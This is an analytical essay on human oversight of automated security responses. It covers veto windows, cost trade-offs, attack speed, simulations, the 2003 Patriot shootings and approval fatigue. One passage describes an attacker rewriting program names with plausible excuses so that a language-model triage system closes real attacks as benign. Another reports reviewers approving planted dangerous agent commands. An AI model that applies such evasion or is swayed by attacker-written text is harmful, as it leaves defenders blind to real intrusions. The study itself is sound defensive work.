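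Drills can provide response times that real incidents don't, but people who expect a drill will respond faster. Drivers who could anticipate a request to take over from the automation responded about half a second sooner, and the mean response time was less than three seconds. Unannounced drills at different hours would be more realistic, though night drills would be unpopular.

A company can also pass SecODD's test by choosing a long limit. With a two-hour limit, nineteen of the twenty responses in the shop's log would count as timely. But a two-hour veto window would let ransomware encrypt files for two hours before the software acted. Measured response times show how long people need, but the company has to work out separately how long it can safely wait for them.

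The remaining option is to have no window where decisions are too many or too fast for people to review. Microsoft came close to this when it made "full" automation the default in Defender. On the shop's night shift, a ten-minute window delays every isolation by up to ten minutes and, judging by the log, gives someone time to stop only three out of eight mistakes. With thousands of requests a day, the chance of stopping a mistake would be far smaller. The analyst's time might then be better spent finding and reversing mistaken isolations.

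But three mistakes in eight are worth catching if each one costs the company a morning's sales. The company might also be able to reduce the number of requests by improving its detection rules or grouping related alerts. Dropping the window whenever the queue gets too long would again help an attacker who sets off false alarms, so it would be safer to decide in advance which types of action get a window. A company might block thousands of outside addresses without asking anyone but keep a window for the few requests a week that would take a customer-facing server offline.

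The case for measuring is the strongest of the three, because without a log nobody can tell whether a fixed minimum is long enough or a window is pointless. Based on its log, the shop could extend its daytime window to fifteen minutes and keep checking whether that is enough. For the night shift, it would have to either pay for a second person on call or give up the window and decide whether the software should wait for approval or act at once.

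## Whether to wait for a person or act first

Faced with the shop's choice at night, between waiting for approval and acting at once, many people in the security industry would act first. Their argument runs like this:

1. Attackers move faster than people can respond.
2. Waiting for a person costs more than an occasional mistaken action.
3. People can undo a mistaken action.
4. So software should act without waiting for approval.

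Several speakers made parts of this argument at RSAC 2026, a security conference held in March. According to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defensive processes when AI agents are attacking. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said that because of scale, companies rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour and prefer technical ones they can automate and prove over time. Shaun Khalfan, who holds the same post at PayPal, said his company had already removed the human from "some high-confidence use cases".

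An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that speed favours acting without waiting for a person. AI can cut the time for gathering and analysing evidence to almost nothing, but the response still moves at a person's pace if a person makes the decision. An attacker who has automated their own decisions will then be faster by orders of magnitude. The piece applies this argument only to certain kinds of decision, and treats cybersecurity as an easier case than weapons because a mistake in a network rarely endangers lives.

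Some people at the conference disagreed. David Boda, head of security at the British lender Nationwide, said he wouldn't let an AI agent lead his defence today, although he saw it as his job to make that possible later. Erez Yalon of the software security company Checkmarx said many organisations weren't mature enough to put AI in control of their security. Both objected more to the timing than to the principle, and neither disputed that attackers are getting faster.

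### How fast attackers move

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access to a network and their move to a second computer. For criminal attacks in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports a case in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access.

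An analyst who approves or vetoes within 10 minutes could stop an attacker who needs 29 minutes to break out, if the alert arrives promptly. But breakout time is measured from the break-in, so if the software takes 20 minutes to notice the attacker, the analyst has only 9 left. As with response times, the average breakout time doesn't show how many attackers need less than 10 minutes.

In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another, which then steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's breach investigators, Mandiant.

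The 22 seconds is the time between one group gaining access and a second group receiving it, not the time a typical attacker takes to do serious damage. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so the hand-off may be over before anyone in the second group acts. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* also reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

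Other intruders are in no hurry. The median time intruders stayed in a network before being detected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. If an intruder has been reading email for two weeks, waiting ten more minutes for an analyst to check the alert will usually make little difference.

CrowdStrike and Google Cloud both sell automated defences, and reports of fast attacks help to sell them. Their figures also cover only the intrusions they see, and Google Cloud's Mandiant mostly sees breaches serious enough for the victim to call in investigators. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

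The Cipher Brief uses a different measure, the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker, shows this time falling below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The drop is a good reason to install security updates quickly, but it is little help in judging whether an analyst has time to look at an alert, because the measured period ends when the first attack begins.

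Some attacks move faster than any human reviewer can respond, and a company can't tell from the first alert whether it is facing one of them. This is a reason to let the software act before a person reviews the alert, but only if the software is fast enough to stop such an attack.

### The 128-second isolation at QNET

Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC that relies on Defender to handle the first five minutes of a serious incident. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download more code from the attacker. Defender isolated the computer without human approval.

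| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection engines flag the activity | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is cut off | 128 |

Defender spent most of this time combining the alerts and choosing a response. If it had then given an analyst ten minutes to object, the isolation would have finished at about 09:35. Microsoft argues that a delay for human review could have let the attacker steal credentials and secure lasting access. That is plausible, but Microsoft saw no attempt to reach another computer before the isolation, so nobody knows what the attacker would have done in those ten minutes. Even 128 seconds would have been too slow to stop the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded.

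Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, although its list of attack techniques puts it at about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the malicious code had already been on the computer for one to 53 minutes when Defender reacted. In that case, earlier detection could have saved more time than removing human approval did.

Acting first is easy to defend in the QNET case because Defender isolated only one workstation, and the isolation would have ended by itself if nobody had reviewed it. A mistake would have interrupted one employee's work for a while. The feature would not have isolated the shop's server, where a mistake would do much more harm, because Microsoft so far supports automatic isolation only on workstations. But QNET is one success, chosen by the company that sells Defender, so it isn't evidence of how often Defender isolates a harmless computer.

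### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

The claim that waiting costs more than a mistaken action is true for some computers and false for others. A simple comparison shows what it depends on. Acting first is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × (F + c × R)

- p is the chance that the attack is real.
- D is the damage that a real attack adds while the software waits.
- F is the loss from a mistaken action that undo cannot recover.
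- c is the cost of a mistaken action per minute.
- R is the number of minutes until someone has undone it.

The left side is the average harm from waiting, since waiting does harm only when the attack is real, and the right side is the average harm from acting, which does harm only when there is no attack.

In another example, software at a company much larger than the shop flags possible ransomware on a server that processes card payments. All the numbers are invented. The attack has a 0.9 chance of being real, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to check. A real attack would do $40,000 of extra damage in that time. Cutting off the server by mistake costs $20,000 a minute, and the company needs 30 minutes to restore it. Nothing is permanently lost, so F is zero.

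Waiting costs $36,000 on average (0.9 × $40,000), and acting costs $60,000 on average (0.1 × $20,000 × 30). The company should therefore wait, even though nine alerts in ten are real.

If the company learns to restore the server in 15 minutes, acting first costs $30,000 and becomes the better choice. The two options cost the same when restoring takes 18 minutes. A company that wants its software to act first can therefore justify doing so by practising recovery, even if its detection doesn't improve.

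Faster recovery does not always justify acting first. Suppose cutting off the server also ruins a batch of payments and costs the company $500,000 that it can't get back. Acting then costs at least 0.1 × $500,000, or $50,000, even if someone restores the server instantly. Waiting costs $36,000, so it remains the better choice however quickly the server can be restored.

A veto window is a third choice. Suppose the company gives an analyst five minutes to object, and the analyst catches 60 per cent of the mistakes. If the damage from a real attack builds up evenly, five minutes of delay adds a quarter of $40,000 when the attack is real, and $9,000 on average. The mistakes the analyst misses cost 40 per cent of the original $60,000, or $24,000. The total is $33,000, slightly less than waiting and far less than acting at once.

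The result is sensitive to the 60 per cent figure, because below 55 per cent the window would cost more than waiting for approval. The company can work out part of the figure from the intervention probability, the chance that a person responds in time, but the figure also depends on whether that person recognises the mistake.

A window can help even in the case with the ruined payments, because it prevents some mistakes. With the same five-minute window and a five-minute undo, each remaining mistake costs $600,000, and the average total cost is again $33,000.

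The shop's owners can use this comparison to decide whether to act first at night. A mistaken six-hour isolation costs them about £12,000. If half the night alerts are real, acting first is better whenever six hours of ransomware would do more than £12,000 of damage, which it easily could. If only one alert in ten is real, the damage would have to exceed £108,000. How often the alerts are right therefore matters far more to the owners' decision than the world's fastest breakout time.

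### Simplifications in the comparison

The most generous assumption is that the reviewer makes no errors. In the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment, about a third of the people working by hand reached the wrong conclusion. Suppose the analyst at the payment company wrongly dismisses one real attack in ten, and each of those costs a further $400,000. That adds 0.9 × 0.1 × $400,000, or $36,000, to the average cost of waiting, bringing it to $72,000. Acting first costs $60,000, so it is now cheaper than waiting, which reverses the original answer. A full comparison would also include mistaken isolations that the analyst approves.

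Assuming that damage grows evenly over time is another simplification. Ransomware may finish encrypting the important files in three minutes, in which case a five-minute window is no better than a twenty-minute one. An attacker who pauses for an hour does no extra damage during either window.

A company can easily enter the wrong R. Google Cloud lifted Railway's suspension after about 19 minutes, but Railway's service took about eight hours to recover. A company that entered 19 minutes instead of 480 would underestimate the cost of a mistaken suspension by a factor of about 25.

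The comparison also treats each alert separately, but mistakes often arrive together. One faulty detection rule can isolate a thousand computers in a morning, and the last will wait much longer to be released than the first. An average over a year without such an incident would not show this. A company might also refuse to risk one ruinous loss even if acting first costs less on average.

Finally, somebody has to estimate p. Randall Degges of Snyk, another software security company, told IT Brew that companies should log the decisions their AI makes and have people check whether they would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100 per cent, he said, companies start to feel confident about removing the person. This is a sensible way to estimate p if the reviewers are usually right. But it measures only how often the software is wrong, so a company could reach 99 per cent agreement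 on a server where one mistake does more harm than all the correct decisions prevent.

### A simulation in which acting first contained fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) directly compares the two policies in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulation included attacks and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software raised alerts, and a language model judged each one.

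Canale then applied two response policies to 73 simulated attacks. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software isolated the suspect immediately if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence, closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent all other alerts to a person.

| Result | Person reviews every alert | Software acts first |
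|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The software took 16 containment actions a day, two of which targeted harmless activity. A stricter version that required 95 per cent confidence took 14 a day, with an average of 1.3 mistakes.

Acting first had a median time about three times as fast as waiting for a person, but it contained roughly half as many attacks, because the model closed real attacks as benign and no person saw the closed alerts. The detection software had raised alerts on 39 of the 73 attacks. When Canale tested two language models on those alerts, they left between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks with no open alert. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so part of the difference in speed may come from which attacks each policy contained.

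The policy that acted first automated both containment and dismissal, and the attacks it missed were ones the software had dismissed. A company could let software isolate computers immediately and still have a person review every alert that the software classifies as harmless. Canale did not test this combination. It would save much less work, since a person would still have to review about 60 of the 76 alerts a day, but it would remove the main reason the faster policy did worse.

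Attackers can also encourage the dismissals. In a separate test, Canale let a simulated attacker rewrite text that a real attacker would control, such as a program's name, and try again after each verdict. Within eight attempts, one model closed 56 per cent of the attacks it had previously left open. A stronger model, tested with up to four attempts, closed 17 per cent, all on the first attempt. The successful attempts mostly used a plausible excuse, such as a program name claiming that the engineering team had authorised an urgent repair. Direct orders to the model rarely worked. An attacker who knew about the shop's migration could name the ransomware after it.

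The simulation can't predict a real company's error rates. Canale drew the human delays from an assumed distribution instead of timing real analysts. The simulated company also faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. With fewer attacks and the same amount of suspicious but harmless activity, a larger share of the automatic actions would be mistakes.

### What 99 per cent precision means

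With two wrong actions in 16, the software is right 87.5 per cent of the time. This measure is called precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. Microsoft claims precision of 99 per cent or more for Defender's automatic containment.

The difference greatly affects the cost comparison. At 99 per cent, acting first is better unless a mistaken action costs more than 99 times the damage from waiting, so the payment company should act at once in every version of the example, even the one with the ruined payments. At 87.5 per cent, acting first is better only if a mistake costs less than seven times the damage from waiting, or $280,000. To stay within that limit, the company would have to restore the server within 14 minutes and lose nothing permanently.

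Microsoft supports its claim with a credible procedure. It runs new detectors in audit mode before releasing them widely, introduces them gradually and has experts review what they do. But it classifies its own successes and mistakes, partly with machine learning, and doesn't say how many actions the percentage is based on. It also doesn't explain how it classifies a mistaken containment that the customer reverses without telling anyone.

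Even if the 99 per cent figure were accurate, it would be an average over many customers and ordinary days. On the night of an unrecorded migration, the chance that mass renaming on the shop's server means ransomware is much lower. A company with unusual systems may have many such nights.

Precision also leaves out the attacks that the software misses. A system could reach 99 per cent by acting only on the most obvious attacks. In Canale's simulation, acting first contained only 17 of 73 attacks, or 23 per cent. Microsoft's figure therefore supports letting Defender act when its confidence is high, but it does not justify having people stop looking for attacks it has missed.

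### Limits set in advance

Most published proposals have people decide beforehand which actions the software may take alone. The software takes easily reversed actions at once and waits for approval before taking irreversible ones. The Cipher Brief objects to the delays of human review, but it also calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calls these limits an "action envelope". A named person defines which actions the software may take and within what bounds. The software acts immediately within the envelope, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. It needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and may not take that action if it can't wait for approval.

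Ghanem sorts actions by five criteria: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can reverse the action, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the evidence. Changing the envelope itself always requires a person.

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, propose three tiers of action for software in a security operations center (SOC). The software may gather information freely. It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second program has checked the evidence. An analyst must click to approve irreversible steps. The software must also write a script to reverse each action before proposing it, and test the action on a simplified copy of the network to see what else would break.

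Their design also shows that little of the delay comes from the software. The software takes a median of 6.3 seconds to get from the first suspicious activity to a recommendation on the analyst's screen, and more than half of that time is spent writing the explanation. According to the paper's abstract, the 6.3 seconds include human approval, but the detailed breakdown has no entry for a person's decision.

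Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel gave a less formal version to IT-Online. He said companies should give software less authority as its actions become harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what. He wants a company's leaders to decide which processes can tolerate immediate action, accepting that perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. He would also enforce the limits through the software's permissions, because a language model may not follow a written instruction.

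The three versions sound alike until they have to classify the same action:

| Version | May run at once | Isolating one computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Actions inside an envelope that a named person has set | At once for a production machine if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it, otherwise after approval |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Reading data, and reversible steps that pass a check | After approval, because they class disconnecting a machine as irreversible |
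| Slankamenac | Actions with little impact that are easy to undo | At once, with little or no approval |

Limits can also apply to which alerts software may dismiss. In the complete system Canale recommends, the alerts with the highest risk scores go straight to analysts, and the language model may close the others only when its stated confidence is at least 90 per cent. These limits greatly reduced the damage from wrong dismissals but did not eliminate it. Over three simulated periods, 25 of the detected attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it wrongly dismissed none of them. Over three later periods, it wrongly dismissed four.

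### Actions that only look reversible

These limits depend on someone knowing which actions people can undo, and the table gives little reason to be confident that anyone does. Three groups of specialists disagreed about whether one of the most common security actions needs approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also classify ending a user's live session as reversible, although it can destroy unsaved work.

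Part of the disagreement is about what "reversible" means. Slankamenac seems to have in mind an employee's laptop, which an analyst can reconnect in seconds. Vallabhaneni and colleagues mention isolated servers that take engineers hours to repair. Both are right about their own example, so a single rule for isolating computers will be wrong for one of these cases.

Ghanem's condition is the most useful of the three because it requires a company to test the restoration before calling an isolation reversible. But Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than the idea of the envelope implies, because they also let software take an urgent action alone when an independent check can confirm it, even if the action is hard to reverse.

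That exception may be justified, because sorting actions only by reversibility leaves out the harm done by waiting. At 99 per cent confidence, the payment company should cut off its server immediately, even though a mistake would ruin $500,000 of payments. A strict rule that irreversible actions must wait would leave the ransomware running. Conversely, an action that someone can fully reverse in 30 minutes should still wait if each minute costs $20,000 and one alert in ten is false.

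The number of computers also matters, because releasing thousands of them from isolation can take hours. Ghanem limits the rate of automatic blocking, so the software has to stop after a certain number of actions. A company could limit isolation the same way, for example by requiring a person's approval to isolate more than five computers within an hour. This would slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so the company has to weigh that danger against the danger of isolating many computers by mistake when it sets the limit.

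Almost all of the shop's six-hour outage happens because nobody has noticed the mistake. If the software phoned the night analyst after every isolation, and somebody undid each mistake within an hour, a mistaken isolation would cost about £2,000 instead of £12,000. With only one alert in ten real, acting first would then be worthwhile against any attack that would do more than £18,000 of damage by morning, down from £108,000 without the calls.

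## Why enough time does not guarantee real control

Suppose the shop's owners solve their timing problem. The software now needs approval to isolate the server, and the analyst has an hour to review the alert. The request reads "Ransomware detected: isolate server?" Underneath, it lists 4,000 renamed files, the program that renamed them and a confidence score of 97 per cent.

The analyst reads everything carefully and approves the isolation after forty minutes, which takes the shop offline. The information on the screen was accurate, and the program had indeed renamed the files far faster than any employee could, but the screen didn't show the migration. A call to the storage team would have settled the matter in minutes, but the request gave no reason to make one. Another hour would not have helped, because the analyst would only have reread the same evidence.

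### What a person needs besides time

A person intervenes meaningfully when the outcome depends on their own judgement of the facts. An analyst who would approve anything the software proposed has no effect on the decision beyond delaying it and adding a name to the log. Meaningful judgement depends on five conditions besides time.

| Condition | What it means in the migration case | What happens without it |
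|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The analyst can find out what the storage team is doing | The analyst rechecks the software's own evidence |
| Competence | The analyst knows that migrations also rename files in bulk | The harmless explanation never comes to mind |
| Authority | The analyst can refuse without asking a manager | The doubt waits for somebody more senior |
| No penalty for saying no | Managers treat a reasonable refusal like a reasonable approval, even if it proves wrong | The analyst approves to stay out of trouble |
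| A workload that allows thought | The analyst has few enough requests to investigate this one | The analyst clicks and moves on |

Information is independent of the software's verdict if it could show that the verdict is wrong. The list of renamed files can't do that, because ransomware and a migration would both produce it. The confidence score can't either, because it only restates the verdict as a number. The company's calendar of planned changes could have, but nobody had entered the migration. Including the server owner's name and phone number in the request would have helped this analyst more than another page of technical detail.

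Informal penalties can also discourage analysts from overriding the software. An analyst who wrongly refuses to isolate a server has let ransomware spread despite an explicit warning, while one who wrongly approves isolation can point to the software's recommendation. Unless managers treat the two mistakes alike, approving is safer for the analyst, regardless of the effect on the business.

Specialists in AI governance have a similar but shorter list. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports their view that a reviewer needs enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something is wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, told Andrews that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, and that experience in a job may not prepare someone to judge a machine's advice about it. An analyst can know ransomware well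 and still not know which harmless activities a particular product mistakes for it.

Walter also mentioned the opposite error, in which people distrust a system whose decision is sound. Refusing many isolations therefore doesn't show that a SOC's analysts review them well.

An analyst can't change most of these conditions by the time an alert arrives. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon system is in service. It treats opaque or unreliable behaviour as a design problem, not an operator problem. A SOC has more freedom, since it may be able to add a phone number to its approval requests in an afternoon, but somebody has to do that before the migration starts.

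### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017) describes it in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (an approval rule). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (a veto). An operator can also abort a missile in flight, but nobody can reverse an impact, so people can only protect against a mistaken shot before then.

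The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in cluttered airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its logic brittle, meaning it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust and rely on that mode.

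During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged at least eight of these engagements successful and called the missile defence a substantial success. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US units, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gives a precision of about 82 per cent.

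The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks. But in 2003, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With that many flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying each aircraft could lead Patriot to fire on a friendly one.

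#### The British Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The computer displayed this symbol because the Tornado's flight path met its very broad criteria, which covered missiles from all over the world.

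The crew's one independent check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, because its IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the missing reply counted as evidence of an enemy. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

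The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost none of the other conditions on the list were met. They had no information that contradicted the computer, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Holding fire could also have killed them, because if the symbol was correct, a missile was about to hit them.

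Sources disagree on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the misclassification and the Tornado's destruction, but that would include the missile's flight. The ministry's figure deserves the most weight because its board of inquiry had witness statements from both British and US personnel.

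Even a minute is short, so this case can't prove that more time would have been useless. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The delay would then have saved the aircraft because the computer would have corrected its own error, even if the crew's judgment had been no better.

The ministry writes that the Patriot crew launched the missile, which killed the Tornado's crew, but doesn't name the operating mode. Hawley's later account implies that Patriot was in automatic mode, which would mean that its crew could have vetoed the launch but saw no reason to. If it was in semi-automatic mode, they approved the launch because they saw no reason to refuse.

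#### The US Navy F-18

After the first shooting, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the units below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

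The standby arrangement had in effect turned the veto into an approval rule, and the director unintentionally gave approval. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to explain the order's effect. An analyst who approves an isolation without knowing the playbook's later steps makes the same kind of mistake, with far smaller consequences.

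#### What the investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair IFF, share information between air-defence systems and give operators more control over Patriot's major actions. Operators would need new software, displays and training for this. The full report is classified, but Hawley quotes its advice to train crews on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

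Hawley's team had traced the shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Tests before the war had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Crews practised routines instead of judgement, in a culture that valued "trusting the system without question". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if regulations require human control and somebody sits at the console.

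The Air Force had responded more abruptly during the war. After Patriot shot down the F-18, it could fire only with specific authorisation from Air Force controllers, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to someone better informed, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval. Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

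The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Hawley reports that operators still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He considers automatic mode necessary against a mass attack, but wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when they can trust it.

Two shootings are not enough to tell how often a human veto works, because any mistaken shots that other crews refused during the war would not appear among the eleven engagements. The cases do show that a crew can have the power to approve or veto a shot and still have no reason to doubt the machine.

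### Trusting the machine and tiring of the questions

General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained that operators trusted automation absolutely. Hawley connects these two observations through automation bias, which can also make people monitor a system less closely.

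Cowen and Williams add monotony, fatigue and long periods without critical decisions to the causes. They prefer management by consent because it keeps the person active, except where there is almost no time to decide. Experiments comparing it with management by exception gave mixed results. They also want the display to make people criticise a proposal and consider alternatives. In a SOC, the software might prompt the analyst to name one harmless explanation before it shows the "Approve" button. An analyst who typed "planned maintenance" might then think to phone the server's owner.

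That exercise would soon become a formality if it came with every alert. Even a person who doesn't trust the software can approve a request because the previous fifty were fine and another fifty are waiting. This is approval fatigue. Showing people the software's past mistakes may correct too much trust, but the remedy for approval fatigue is to send them fewer requests.

#### What developers approve

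Some of the highest published approval rates come from software development. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses an AI agent to write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent.

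A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a safe plan for being clumsy and has little reason to reject a safe command. The gap between the two rates could be due to this difference as much as to how closely people review plans and commands.

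Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because it planted requests that reviewers should have refused. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

| Result | Testers | Anthropic's automated check |
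|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, out of 1,053 | 143 | 937 |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 89% |
| Refused early in a session | About 17% | Roughly the same throughout |
| Refused after 50 or more requests | About 5% | Roughly the same throughout |

The early figure may be the more worrying. Fatigue can explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the beginning. They may have cared less than they would at work, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake had no consequences for them. On the other hand, the command on the screen was clearly dangerous, while a reviewer in the migration case would have no such clue.

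Adding a person behind the automated check would have helped very little here. The testers refused only six commands that the software allowed, so the software and testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 instead of 937.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The experiment also counts only dangerous commands, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands its check would have refused. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on the check.

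Many users had already weakened the approval rule on their own. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that measures only the requests people answer would miss all the actions that now run without one.

None of these people were security analysts, and SOC staff get different questions, but the result can still show how much depends on the reviewer. The payment company's five-minute veto window cost $33,000 on average if the analyst caught 60 per cent of mistaken isolations. With an analyst who caught 13.6 per cent, the same window would cost about $60,800, slightly more than acting at once. Waiting twenty minutes for that analyst's approval would cost about $87,800, because the company would suffer both the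 delay and most of the mistakes.

A SOC could measure its own reviewers in the same way, by occasionally planting a request to isolate a healthy test server and recording who refuses it. This would test judgement as well as speed. Managers would have to use the results to improve the requests, because punishing the analysts who failed would add the kind of penalty that makes people approve defensively.

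### Whether review afterwards escapes the problem

An analyst who reviews an isolation after it has run has one advantage over an analyst who approves it beforehand, because the reviewer can use its effects as evidence. For example, customers may complain about error pages, or the storage team may report that its migration has stopped. These reports don't come from the security software, and they can show that its verdict was wrong.

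Later review loses its advantage if the reviewer sees no new information. An analyst who opens the closed case the next morning may see the same 4,000 renamed files, the same score and a green tick beside "Server isolated", and will then probably agree with the software too. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists give different explanations for why human control fails, and not all of these support reviewing decisions afterwards.

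#### Control without a button

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

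The migration case fails on tracking because the software didn't respond to the company's good reason for leaving the server alone. If an analyst approves the action without knowing that reason, it still has no influence on what the software does. Software that checked a complete record of approved work could satisfy tracking without asking anyone at the time. The F-18 case fails on tracing at the console because the tactical director did not understand what the order would do.

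Releasing the server afterwards doesn't make the original isolation any more responsive to the company's reasons, but it can improve the next decision if the analyst records why the isolation was wrong and somebody changes the detection rule. The two conditions for real control are hard to meet, and they don't tell a company how much understanding is enough. But they draw attention to the people who configure the software as well as the person on shift.

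#### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies can also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public gets a say in the decision.

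A promise that automated actions can be undone can serve the same purpose. Microsoft cited the ability to undo remediation as one of its reasons for making full automation the default in Defender. That is a good reason only if customers notice mistakes and reverse them quickly. Post-execution review therefore has the same problem when a supplier offers it as reassurance without figures on this.

Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet for some parts of reversing a decision than for human judgement. A rehearsal can show whether the release procedure works, but it is harder to test whether anyone would have noticed the mistake. Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people often can't avoid, so the argument that the public should have a say applies less directly to a shop that protects its own server.

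#### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

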